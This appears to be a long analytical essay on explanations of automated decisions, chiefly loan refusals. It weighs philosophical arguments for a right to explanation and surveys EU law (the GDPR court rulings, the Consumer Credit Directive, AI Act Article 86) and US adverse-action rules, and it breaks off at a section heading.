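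For the third premise, Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them after taking personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, used that information to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father, so the kind of evidence that seems to have been enough for Behm may not be enough for them without an explanation. Someone who discovers that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that employers use it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this is a doubtful sign.

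She thinks people who want to challenge a decision are owed the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need the rule and some general facts about how people come to satisfy it, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. Neither requires a description of how the model handled one application, such as a SHAP chart. Her example is an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were entitled to benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing the details of how the system had handled their own cases.

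The main objection is that a simple explanation may leave out what matters, a detailed one may be useful only to experts, and writing one for each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers should describe their rules at a high level and that people should have free expert help in using the descriptions. Welfare caseworkers in Indiana used to provide this kind of help. After the state automated its system, people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" had nobody to call to find out which document or signature was missing.

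For complex models, Vredenburgh relies partly on surrogates whose outputs match the original's. Yet the global surrogate for the loan formula matches every decision and still misleads the applicant about her payment history. Vredenburgh accepts that some models can be summarised only roughly and somewhat inaccurately. She would rule out such a model if it distributes harms or entitlements and people have no opportunity to learn how to satisfy it. She treats credit as an entitlement, so her argument leads to something close to Rudin's conclusion for any lender whose model cannot be summarised accurately.

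Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. According to a summary by the research group MINT, Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh herself concedes that explaining why a benefit was refused cannot overturn the decision if there is no appeals process, and that it is sometimes better to give people more ways to obtain a good than to advise them on how to compete for it.

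### Respect

Another argument is that explanation is good in itself. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, trace this argument to concerns about autonomy, dignity and personhood. In one version, people can understand and respond to reasons, so anyone who exercises power over them should treat them as able to do so. On this view, a lender that refuses someone a loan without giving reasons treats her as an item to sort, so it owes her its reasons whether or not she can act on them.

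This argument covers the applicant who cannot expect a higher income and does not suspect discrimination. It also suggests that a chart of SHAP values is not the kind of answer she is owed. Nobody at the lender treated "−40 for income" as a reason for anything, so giving her the chart would not show her much respect.

Selbst and Barocas accept that explanation has inherent value, but they find that value hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness, and they think it gives little guidance about what form an explanation should take. It does at least rule out false explanations. They cite the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people may accept an unfavourable outcome more readily if they consider the procedure fair. That gives a lender a motive to explain its decisions, but also to make the explanations soothing, and a made-up reason could leave an applicant feeling respected even though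 the lender has deceived her.

### Errors, challenges and better outcomes

The instrumental argument is that reasons are useful, because decisions sometimes rest on mistakes and the person affected often knows things that the decision-maker does not. Suppose the lender took the applicant's income from an old payslip and she has since moved to a better-paid job. Her correct score is 60 and she should have the loan. She can spot the mistake if the lender tells her that it refused her because of low income, but not if it tells her only that she didn't meet its criteria.

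Explanations of single decisions are much better at exposing wrong data than wrong rules. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions, but, as Selbst and Barocas note, their only example of this involves inaccurate or missing data. Wachter and colleagues also concede that someone who wants to contest a decision will probably need to understand the logic behind it. Selbst and Barocas conclude that the real value of counterfactuals is helping people change their behaviour to get a different result.

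They warn that advice about how to satisfy a model takes the model for granted, and so shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the people who designed the system to the people it affects. They compare it with privacy notices, which are supposed to protect people by informing them but often leave them to protect themselves from more powerful companies. An applicant who is told to "earn more" has to make all the changes, even if the real problem is that the lender deleted half its payment records.

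The free experts Vredenburgh proposes would reduce that burden, and she agrees that people should not have to spend their lives learning to deal with institutions. But the objection is strongest when the lender only has to provide advice. It is not a reason to avoid telling the applicant about a mistake she can correct. A duty to justify the formula would shift the work back to the lender.

### Inscrutable and non-intuitive models

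Selbst and Barocas think that people who call for explanations often confuse two problems. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them in practice. It is non-intuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. For example, one study found that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer. If a lender's formula added 10 points for the same behaviour, anyone could work out their score, but nobody could explain how installing a browser relates to repaying a loan.

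Inscrutable and non-intuitive models also need different remedies. Most explanation methods and laws are designed to provide an understandable description of a model's rules, which addresses inscrutability. If a model is non-intuitive, people need an explanation of why its rules are what they are, which no description of the model provides.

People usually rely on intuition to judge whether a model's pattern makes sense. In the pneumonia case, a little knowledge of asthma is enough to make someone doubt the model. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, a doctor would not have known whether to discard the pattern or learn from it. Intuition can also make a wrong account seem right. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which seems a natural mistake, since wolves live in snowy places. While writing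 their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered this finding but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and the opposite mistake would have seemed just as natural.

Some legal scholars would forbid models from using features without an intuitive link to the outcome, at least where the results disadvantage a protected group. Selbst and Barocas object that this would throw out valid discoveries, which are much of the point of machine learning. They would rather require developers to document how they built the model, including:

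- the aims and constraints they started with,
- how these influenced the choice of data, features and target,
- how staff use the model's output to reach decisions.

A description of a lender's model would not show what the lender chose to predict or how it uses the predictions. Lenders may train their models to predict either defaults or profit. One lender may automatically reject anybody whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while a credit union sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender could use an ordinary default model to find vulnerable people and charge them more.

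They illustrate the benefit with an imaginary lawsuit. A lender's model uses social media data, which predict default for no obvious reason, and the model rejects Black applicants disproportionately. If the court insists on an intuitive link between the data and default, the engineer can only reply that the two are statistically related, and the lender loses. But the documents might show that her team had tested the model without the social media data and found that removing them made the disparity worse.

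Selbst and Barocas admit that documentation will not settle every case, and that it is hard to say how far cost should excuse a lender's choices. Developers could publish the documents as an impact statement, as American agencies do for environmental decisions, or keep them private until a regulator or court asks for them. Private documents would help the applicant only if someone with the power to demand them took up her case. The company would also have to be honest, since it writes the record itself and can leave out alternatives it would prefer not to discuss.

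### Accuracy instead of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, demands for explanation can do harm. People expect experts to explain their recommendations because, in a field like structural engineering, the explanation conveys reliable knowledge of causes. Medicine has much less of this knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory about why breast cancer returns, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Careful testing was a better guide than explanation in both cases, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice". He would permit black-box models only for the specific tasks researchers have tested them on, preferably in trials against standard care.

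Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. An accurate system doesn't help patients if their doctors won't use it. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

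London's argument is persuasive about medicine, but it transfers poorly to lending. Doctors and patients usually want the same outcome, while a lender can profit from a rule that treats some applicants badly. Accuracy is also harder to test in lending, because a lender finds out whether the people it approves repay but never learns whether the people it refuses would have done so, and wrongful refusals are what the applicant is worried about. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of default would only partly justify a refusal, because it would not show that the lender is entitled to use it, and the applicant could reasonably ask for the rest of the justification.

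### The double-standard objection

Human decision-makers are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Psychologists have found some support for this. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges or doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

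Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the double standard argument, which has two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is easy to doubt, because if a loan officer and a neural network are equally opaque, perhaps both should be more transparent. Vredenburgh's argument implies that they should, since it applies to any institution with enough power over people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further, arguing that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified.

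The first premise also holds only for the causes of a decision, not for its justification. A loan officer's thinking may be hard to trace, but her manager can still ask her to justify a refusal, check her answer against the bank's policy and overrule her. The double-standard objection therefore works against anyone who insists on following every step of a model's computation, but not against an applicant who wants a justification, because she would be entitled to expect one from a human. There are also practical reasons to ask more of a model. It may apply one bad rule to every applicant, whereas an officer's prejudices affect only the people she deals with. Vredenburgh adds that explanations are easier to produce for algorithms than for people.

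### Górski's case for "justifiable AI"

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies the distinction between explanation and justification to consumer credit. He borrows two terms from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone actually arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification is the case they can make for it. A judge's mood may influence a ruling, but the parties expect legal reasons and not a record of the judge's neurons firing. Górski complains that explainable AI often gives borrowers the equivalent of the neurons. His argument has three steps:

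1. "Explanation", in the technical sense, developed to meet the needs of people who build AI systems.
2. Consumers need knowledge that they can use to understand a decision and protect their interests.
3. Raw output from explanation methods does not give them this, and neither does a statement that the lender used AI.

He concludes that the right to explanation in European credit law should include a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. Without a legal justification, he writes, the right is a "regulatory fiction". The justification should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them to the decision with a logical argument. A bank should not be able to simply say that a credit-scoring agency gave a low score, just as a Polish court cannot simply say that an expert witness has decided the matter.

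As a hypothetical example, the lender might justify its refusal to the applicant by stating that its records show she has a low income, that 15% of its past borrowers with similar incomes defaulted, that it loses money when more than 8% do, and that the law allows it to consider income. She could challenge each of these statements, which she could not do with a SHAP value of −40.

The third step of the argument is convincing, and the loan example supports it. The first is too sweeping, because Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations for the people affected, not for developers. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the second step, because knowledge that people can use is not the same as a justification. "You would have got the loan with a high income" may be useful to the applicant without justifying the decision, while a thorough justification may give her nothing to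 act on. Górski makes a better argument when he remarks that borrowers have a right to express their point of view and need arguments to contest a decision. That does require the lender to give its reasons, so that the applicant can answer them.

A justification alone would also be easy to fake. The lender could write a respectable letter about income when its model had relied on her postcode. Górski suggests that large language models could write justifications from the facts of a case and the output of explanation methods, but he warns that these may be only "seemingly convincing". He proposes supporting them with logical rules written by experts. Whoever writes the letter, someone has to check that its reasons match the factors the model used. Górski is therefore right to ask for justification in addition to technical explanation, but his title goes further than his argument.

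## The right to an explanation in European Union law

If the refused applicant's lender is in the European Union, she can legally demand an explanation, whether or not the lender has a moral duty to give one. Four EU laws give people a right of this kind. They overlap, but differ on who must explain, which decisions they must explain and how much they must say.

| Law | Who must explain | Which decisions | What they must explain | Applies from |
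|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | the controller, which decides why and how to use the data | significant decisions based solely on automated processing | the logic involved and the expected consequences | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | the lender | credit checks that involve automated processing | the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
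| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | the platform | decisions that an automated system takes or supports | the decision and, in serious cases, the reasons in writing | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the deployer, which uses the system | significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, though this is open to dispute |

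### The GDPR and the dispute over its meaning

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) write that credit checks probably come under the last exception, because credit legislation regulates them. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) lets the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself include suitable safeguards.

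Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" among the safeguards, but Article 22 does not mention explanations. Recitals are numbered paragraphs that come before a law's articles and give the reasons for the law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 require a company to disclose automated decision-making of the kind covered by Article 22 and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the company collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else, and Article 15 when the person asks what the company holds. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether "the logic involved" meant the logic of the system in general or of a decision about one person.

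Goodman and Flaxman started the argument in 2016 with *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They predicted that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least show how the input features relate to the predictions, so that someone could check, for instance, whether a model is less likely to recommend loans to minority applicants.

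Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision, and information that a company gives before a decision from information it gives afterwards. They argue that the GDPR guarantees only general information, for these reasons:

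- Recital 71 is not binding, and the legislators considered putting a right to explanation in the articles but left it out.
- Companies have to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 around the time they obtain the data. No decision exists yet, so the information can only be general.
- Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, and "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, so it probably requires the same general information.

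They also warned that companies might avoid Article 22 by giving a human a minor part in the decision, so that it was no longer "solely" automated. They concluded that only a limited right to be informed remained.

Selbst and Powles defended the right later that year in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They argue that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is probably not an engineer, and must help them use their other rights. It is hard to contest a decision under Article 22(3) without knowing why the company made it. They also reject the sharp distinction between general and specific explanations, because a person who knows a system's complete logic and their own data can work out what it did in their case.

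That last point is true of the loan formula, since an applicant can work out her own result if the lender publishes the formula and threshold. It is much less true of a neural network, for which a general explanation is usually a list of the data used and perhaps the average importance of each feature. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's distinction therefore matters most for people affected by the decisions that are hardest to understand. Their argument from timing is weaker for Article 15, since a person can make an access request after a refusal. Selbst and Powles have the better argument about purpose, because a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who has to guess the grounds for it.

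National courts tended towards the narrower view. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam held that a company has to disclose only the aggregate weights that apply to all its cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. Courts generally agreed that companies need not give people enough information to recalculate their own scores. Aggregate weights could easily mislead an individual because, as Górski points out, a model may give income half the weight overall even though someone's credit history decided their case.

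### A score can be a decision

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first considered companies that produce scores for others to use. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

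In December 2023 the Court rejected this argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would be unable to get an explanation, because the bank did not know the logic behind the score and the agency, which did, would not count as having made a decision.

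After SCHUFA, it is also harder to avoid Article 22 by involving a human. Lawyers already agreed that a human makes no difference unless they have the training and authority to depart from the system's proposal. But, as Wendehorst and Dorffner explain, many thought Article 22 did not apply once a qualified person reviewed each case, even if that person nearly always followed the computer. Under SCHUFA, an agency's score can count as a decision even when a bank employee approves or refuses the loan, if the employee does so mainly because of the score. The Court did not give a figure for how strongly the bank must rely on the score. As the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes, the Court also left open how much the agency has to tell people.

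### What the explanation must contain

The Court took up that question in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, had automatically assessed the customer's credit standing as too low. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not providing meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not giving adequate reasons why it could not. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

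According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person is "entitled to an explanation" of how the decision about them was taken. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. Arthur Cox adds that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either, and that the company may have to show the person the credit profile it created about them. The explanation must enable the person to express a view on the decision and contest it, which is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued.

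The Court suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt helped propose in the same year they denied that the legal right existed. The Court offered it as one suitable method, so companies may use others.

If the loan decision came under Article 22, the judgment would affect the lender's choice of explanation:

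- The bare formula would probably fail, although it is the most complete explanation available. The lender could turn it into an acceptable one by writing out the sum: everyone starts with 20 points, the applicant gained 10 for low debt, and she needed 60.
- A statement that she would have got the loan with a high income follows the Court's suggestion. So does a statement that a clean payment history would have made no difference, which she might find just as useful.
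- The global surrogate should fail despite matching every decision, because it describes a procedure that the lender did not apply.
- A SHAP chart describes the real model, but it might still fail, because the applicant could easily misread −10 for payment history and so misunderstand how the lender used her data.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness to the model part of the legal standard. An applicant would struggle to enforce this requirement because she usually cannot compare the explanation with the model.

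The SCHUFA judgment ensures that somebody who understands the score has to explain it. But if a lender sets the threshold, the agency that calculated the score may not be able to explain a refusal. The agency can say how many points a higher income would have added, but not whether they would have been enough, unless the lender has disclosed its threshold.

The judgment also does not clearly require a company to justify its procedure. A lender could accurately describe its procedure without saying why it ignores the payment records of people with modest incomes. The European Data Protection Board endorses guidelines that go further. According to Górski, companies should explain under these guidelines why they consider the categories of data pertinent and why the profile is relevant to the decision. An applicant could dispute either explanation, but the guidelines are not legally binding.

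### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had before it. The Court held that a company cannot refuse an explanation on this ground alone. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever access would expose a trade secret.

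This procedure at least lets someone outside the company examine the model. Arthur Cox advises companies to reduce the risk of disclosure by preparing a simple explanation of the process and the data, so that they need not discuss technical details such as algorithms. The advice is sensible, but it shows a weakness in the procedure. An applicant who receives a simple, plausible explanation has little reason to ask for more, so the authority may never see the model.

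### Consumer credit

Applicants for personal loans can now rely on a more specific rule, Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which Górski regards as the central provision on explanations of credit scores. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The applicant may then obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation from the lender. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. The applicant may also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

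This solves two problems with the GDPR. First, the applicant qualifies if the assessment involved any automated processing of her data, so she does not have to show that the decision was solely automated or that the lender drew strongly on a score. Second, the duty to explain falls on the lender, which knows the threshold.

The directive is less clear about what the lender has to say. Górski complains that "logic", "significance" and "effects" are vague enough to cover anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a full set of mathematical formulas. Because the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, he treats the GDPR as an important guide to interpreting the directive. If courts agree, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should rule out both extremes, because the statement would not tell the applicant how the lender used her data and she probably could not understand the formulas.

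An explanation may also reveal that the lender used data it should not have. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that under the directive, lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use sensitive categories of data, such as health data, or information from social networks. In Selbst and Barocas's imaginary lawsuit, the lender needed documents to defend its use of social media data, but a European consumer lender could not defend that use at all.

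Directives work through national legislation, so the applicant would rely on her own country's version of this one. Member states had to apply their versions from 20 November 2026. The directive protects only consumers, so it does not help a shopkeeper who borrows for her business. Mortgages come under separate rules.

### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. The platform must give the explanation in plain language, orally or in writing, and must provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision.

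The platform must give the worker written reasons for some decisions even if the worker doesn't ask for them, including decisions to suspend or close an account, refuse payment or change the worker's contractual status. The reasons must arrive by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to give a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting the decision, or offer compensation if correction is impossible.

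If a platform suspends a courier because customers have cancelled many of her orders, a SHAP chart could show that cancellations lowered her score. Unlike the chart, a conversation about the facts and reasons would tell her which orders the platform counted and let her point out that a restaurant was closed on the night in question. Of the four laws, this one comes closest to the kind of answer Górski wants for borrowers, since it gives workers reasons they can dispute and a person to discuss them with. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account, so the platform cannot leave the decision to the system and have a human explain it afterwards.

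### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk. They include assessing job applicants, marking students, deciding on public benefits and scoring people's creditworthiness, though not detecting financial fraud. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops or markets a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If a lender buys its scoring software from another company, that company is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

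Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limitations and, where applicable, the features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. As Górski observes, these duties concern the relationship between provider and deployer. They could help a loan officer understand a score, but the applicant cannot invoke them.

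Only Article 86 gives her something to ask for. It applies to a person if:

- a deployer made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III,
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way,
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Wendehorst and Dorffner call this the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. The European Parliament added it in June 2023, and neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position included a similar right.

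It is uncertain how large a part the system must have played in a decision for Article 86 to apply. The article covers decisions "on the basis of" the system's output, but Recital 171 refers to decisions based mainly on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that SCHUFA removed much of the need for a separate right. They argue that legislators cannot have meant to pass a rule that adds nothing to the GDPR, so Article 86 must go somewhat further and cover any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome. Their conclusion is sensible, but the Parliament added Article 86 six months before SCHUFA, so the overlap may be partly an accident. A company that wanted a narrower reading could also cite Recital 171.

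The right in Article 86 does not cover safety systems for critical infrastructure, and EU or national law may restrict it further. Article 6(3) also removes some Annex III systems from the high-risk category, for example those that only prepare material for a human assessment. Most commentators believe that nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86 for these systems. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree when the exemption applies to the provider's system itself, but they would not let a deployer avoid explaining a high-risk system by claiming to have used it only for a minor task. Credit scoring systems are unlikely to be exempt under Article 6(3), because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act.

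The most important exception for the loan applicant is Article 86(3), which says that Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide the right elsewhere. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides an explanation. Günther and colleagues write that a refused loan applicant has the right under certain circumstances. The phrase "to the extent" favours a middle position. Someone who wants a personal loan will rarely need Article 86. The shopkeeper who borrows for her business cannot use the directive, and if a loan officer used a score but made a real decision, she may not be able to use the GDPR either. Article 86 could then fill the gap. It probably matters most outside lending, for instance to a job applicant whom a manager rejects after reading a ranking by recruitment software.

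### Whether Article 86 already applies

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties in Articles 13 and 14. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national authorities that will supervise compliance.

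Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation did not amend it. On the simplest reading, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave before the change. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the remaining provisions apply from 2 August unless the regulation delayed them, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns businesses against assuming a general postponement. The reasons for the delay also have little to do with Article 86, since a lender does not need a technical standard to explain why it refused a loan.

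There are two arguments for a later date. The first is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes credit-scoring systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk and that it therefore owes no explanation. The counterargument is that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists.

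The second argument relies on Article 111(2). Under that provision, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems in service before the new dates only if the systems' design changes significantly after those dates. Every credit-scoring system now in use was in service before December 2027. Read literally, the provision would exempt the operators of these systems from Article 86 today, and indefinitely if they never significantly changed the design. Operators of systems meant for public authorities would have until August 2030 to comply.

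That literal reading goes too far, because it would suspend other duties that lawyers treat as already in force. For example, Annex III includes emotion-recognition systems, and Article 50 requires deployers to tell people when they use one. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, lists this duty among those that took effect on 2 August 2026, without exempting existing systems. If Article 111(2) doesn't suspend Article 50 for existing systems, it is hard to see why it should suspend Article 86. However, Article 111(2) expressly preserves only the prohibitions in Article 5, which suggests that it suspends everything else.

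The first reading fits the structure of the Act better, but a lender would have a respectable defence until a court decides. Neither A&O Shearman's timetable nor the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* mentions Article 86, so a business relying on them could easily overlook the question.

Even if Article 86 applies, people may find it difficult to use before December 2027. A person first has to know that a high-risk system played a part, and Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell them, has been postponed. Some legal commentators had already complained that Article 86 belonged beside Article 26, where it would have been postponed too. The deployer may also have trouble answering, because the provider does not yet have to supply the information that Article 13 requires. As a partial remedy, Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that a company should have to give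 some account of how it reached its decision when a person only suspects that it used such a system, if there is objective evidence, such as how common these systems are in the industry.

Enforcement is similarly incomplete. A person who sues for damages over a missing explanation has to show a loss. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, that loss would mainly be a poorer chance of challenging the decision. Consumer organisations may be in a stronger position. A&O Shearman notes that they have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since July 2026, so one case could settle the date for many people.

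### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend the GDPR, but a second regulation, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, and the draft would replace this with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It also specifies that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, so a lender could automate its refusals with less legal risk. The draft keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. It also keeps the duty to provide meaningful information about the decision's logic, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment depends on that duty.

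A less prominent change in the draft could affect explanations more. It would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. If a loan applicant asked for an explanation because she was considering a discrimination claim, the lender could try to call that abuse. This would be hard to reconcile with the Court's view that the explanation exists to help people challenge decisions.

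In August 2026, Kowalski reported that the Parliament was still considering the draft, that a committee decision was pending, and that further negotiations were likely. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027. Until then, the existing Article 22 applies as the Court has interpreted it.

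## Duties to give reasons in the United States and other countries

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending, to require lenders to give refused applicants a statement of reasons. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so Americans have avoided the European dispute over which decisions count as "solely" automated. However, a lender can comply by saying very little.

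### Specific and principal reasons

Under ECOA, a lender that takes "adverse action" against an applicant must give her a written statement of specific reasons or tell her how to get one. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists the purposes that courts and Congress have given for the duty. Requiring lenders to explain their decisions is meant to make them less likely to discriminate and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake. Congress also expected the notices to encourage competition between lenders.

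Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires the reasons to be "specific" and to indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. It is not enough to say that someone fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The Official Interpretations, a commentary on the regulation, add some detail:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
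- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It must give the real reason even if the applicant may not see the connection with credit. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
- It "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant".

The last point greatly limits the duty. If a lender's model penalised people for using the web browser that came with their computer, the lender would have to tell them so, but it would not have to explain how their browser relates to repaying a loan.

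The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a duty for lenders that rely on outside information, such as a credit agency's score. The lender must disclose the score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit. Listing these factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and not why the lender refused credit. For example, late payments might have lowered an applicant's score when the lender refused her because of her income.

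### What the refused applicant would receive

The lender in the loan example could comply with ECOA by telling the applicant that her income was too low. It would not have to mention the 60-point threshold or tell her that a high income alone would have got her the loan. This reason would let her notice an out-of-date income figure, but it would be less useful for planning because she would not know how much more she needs to earn. The modest earner with a perfect payment record would get the same reason, and would not learn that her record had no effect on the decision.

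It is less clear whether the lender may also list the applicant's payment history. Regulation B does not prescribe a method for picking reasons from a scoring system, and the Official Interpretations accept more than one. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. This choice is much like choosing a reference for SHAP, and it can change which reasons the letter gives. The applicant falls short only on income when compared with someone who was only just approved, but her payment history also counts slightly against her when compared with the average of all eight possible applications. A lender that used the average and listed every negative factor would therefore include both.

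The second letter is hard to defend, since a clean payment history would not have raised her score. A lender could reply that its model does score payment history and that it used an accepted kind of comparison. But the commentary's methods suit a traditional scorecard, in which each factor adds its own points. They do not settle how to treat a factor that, like payment history here, matters only in combination with another.

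The choice of comparison matters more for the applicant with nothing in her favour, who scores 20. Her second reason is debt if the lender compares her with someone who passed because of high income and low debt, but history if that person passed because of high income and a clean history. Both people scored close to the threshold, so the lender could reasonably justify either letter.

### The CFPB's circulars

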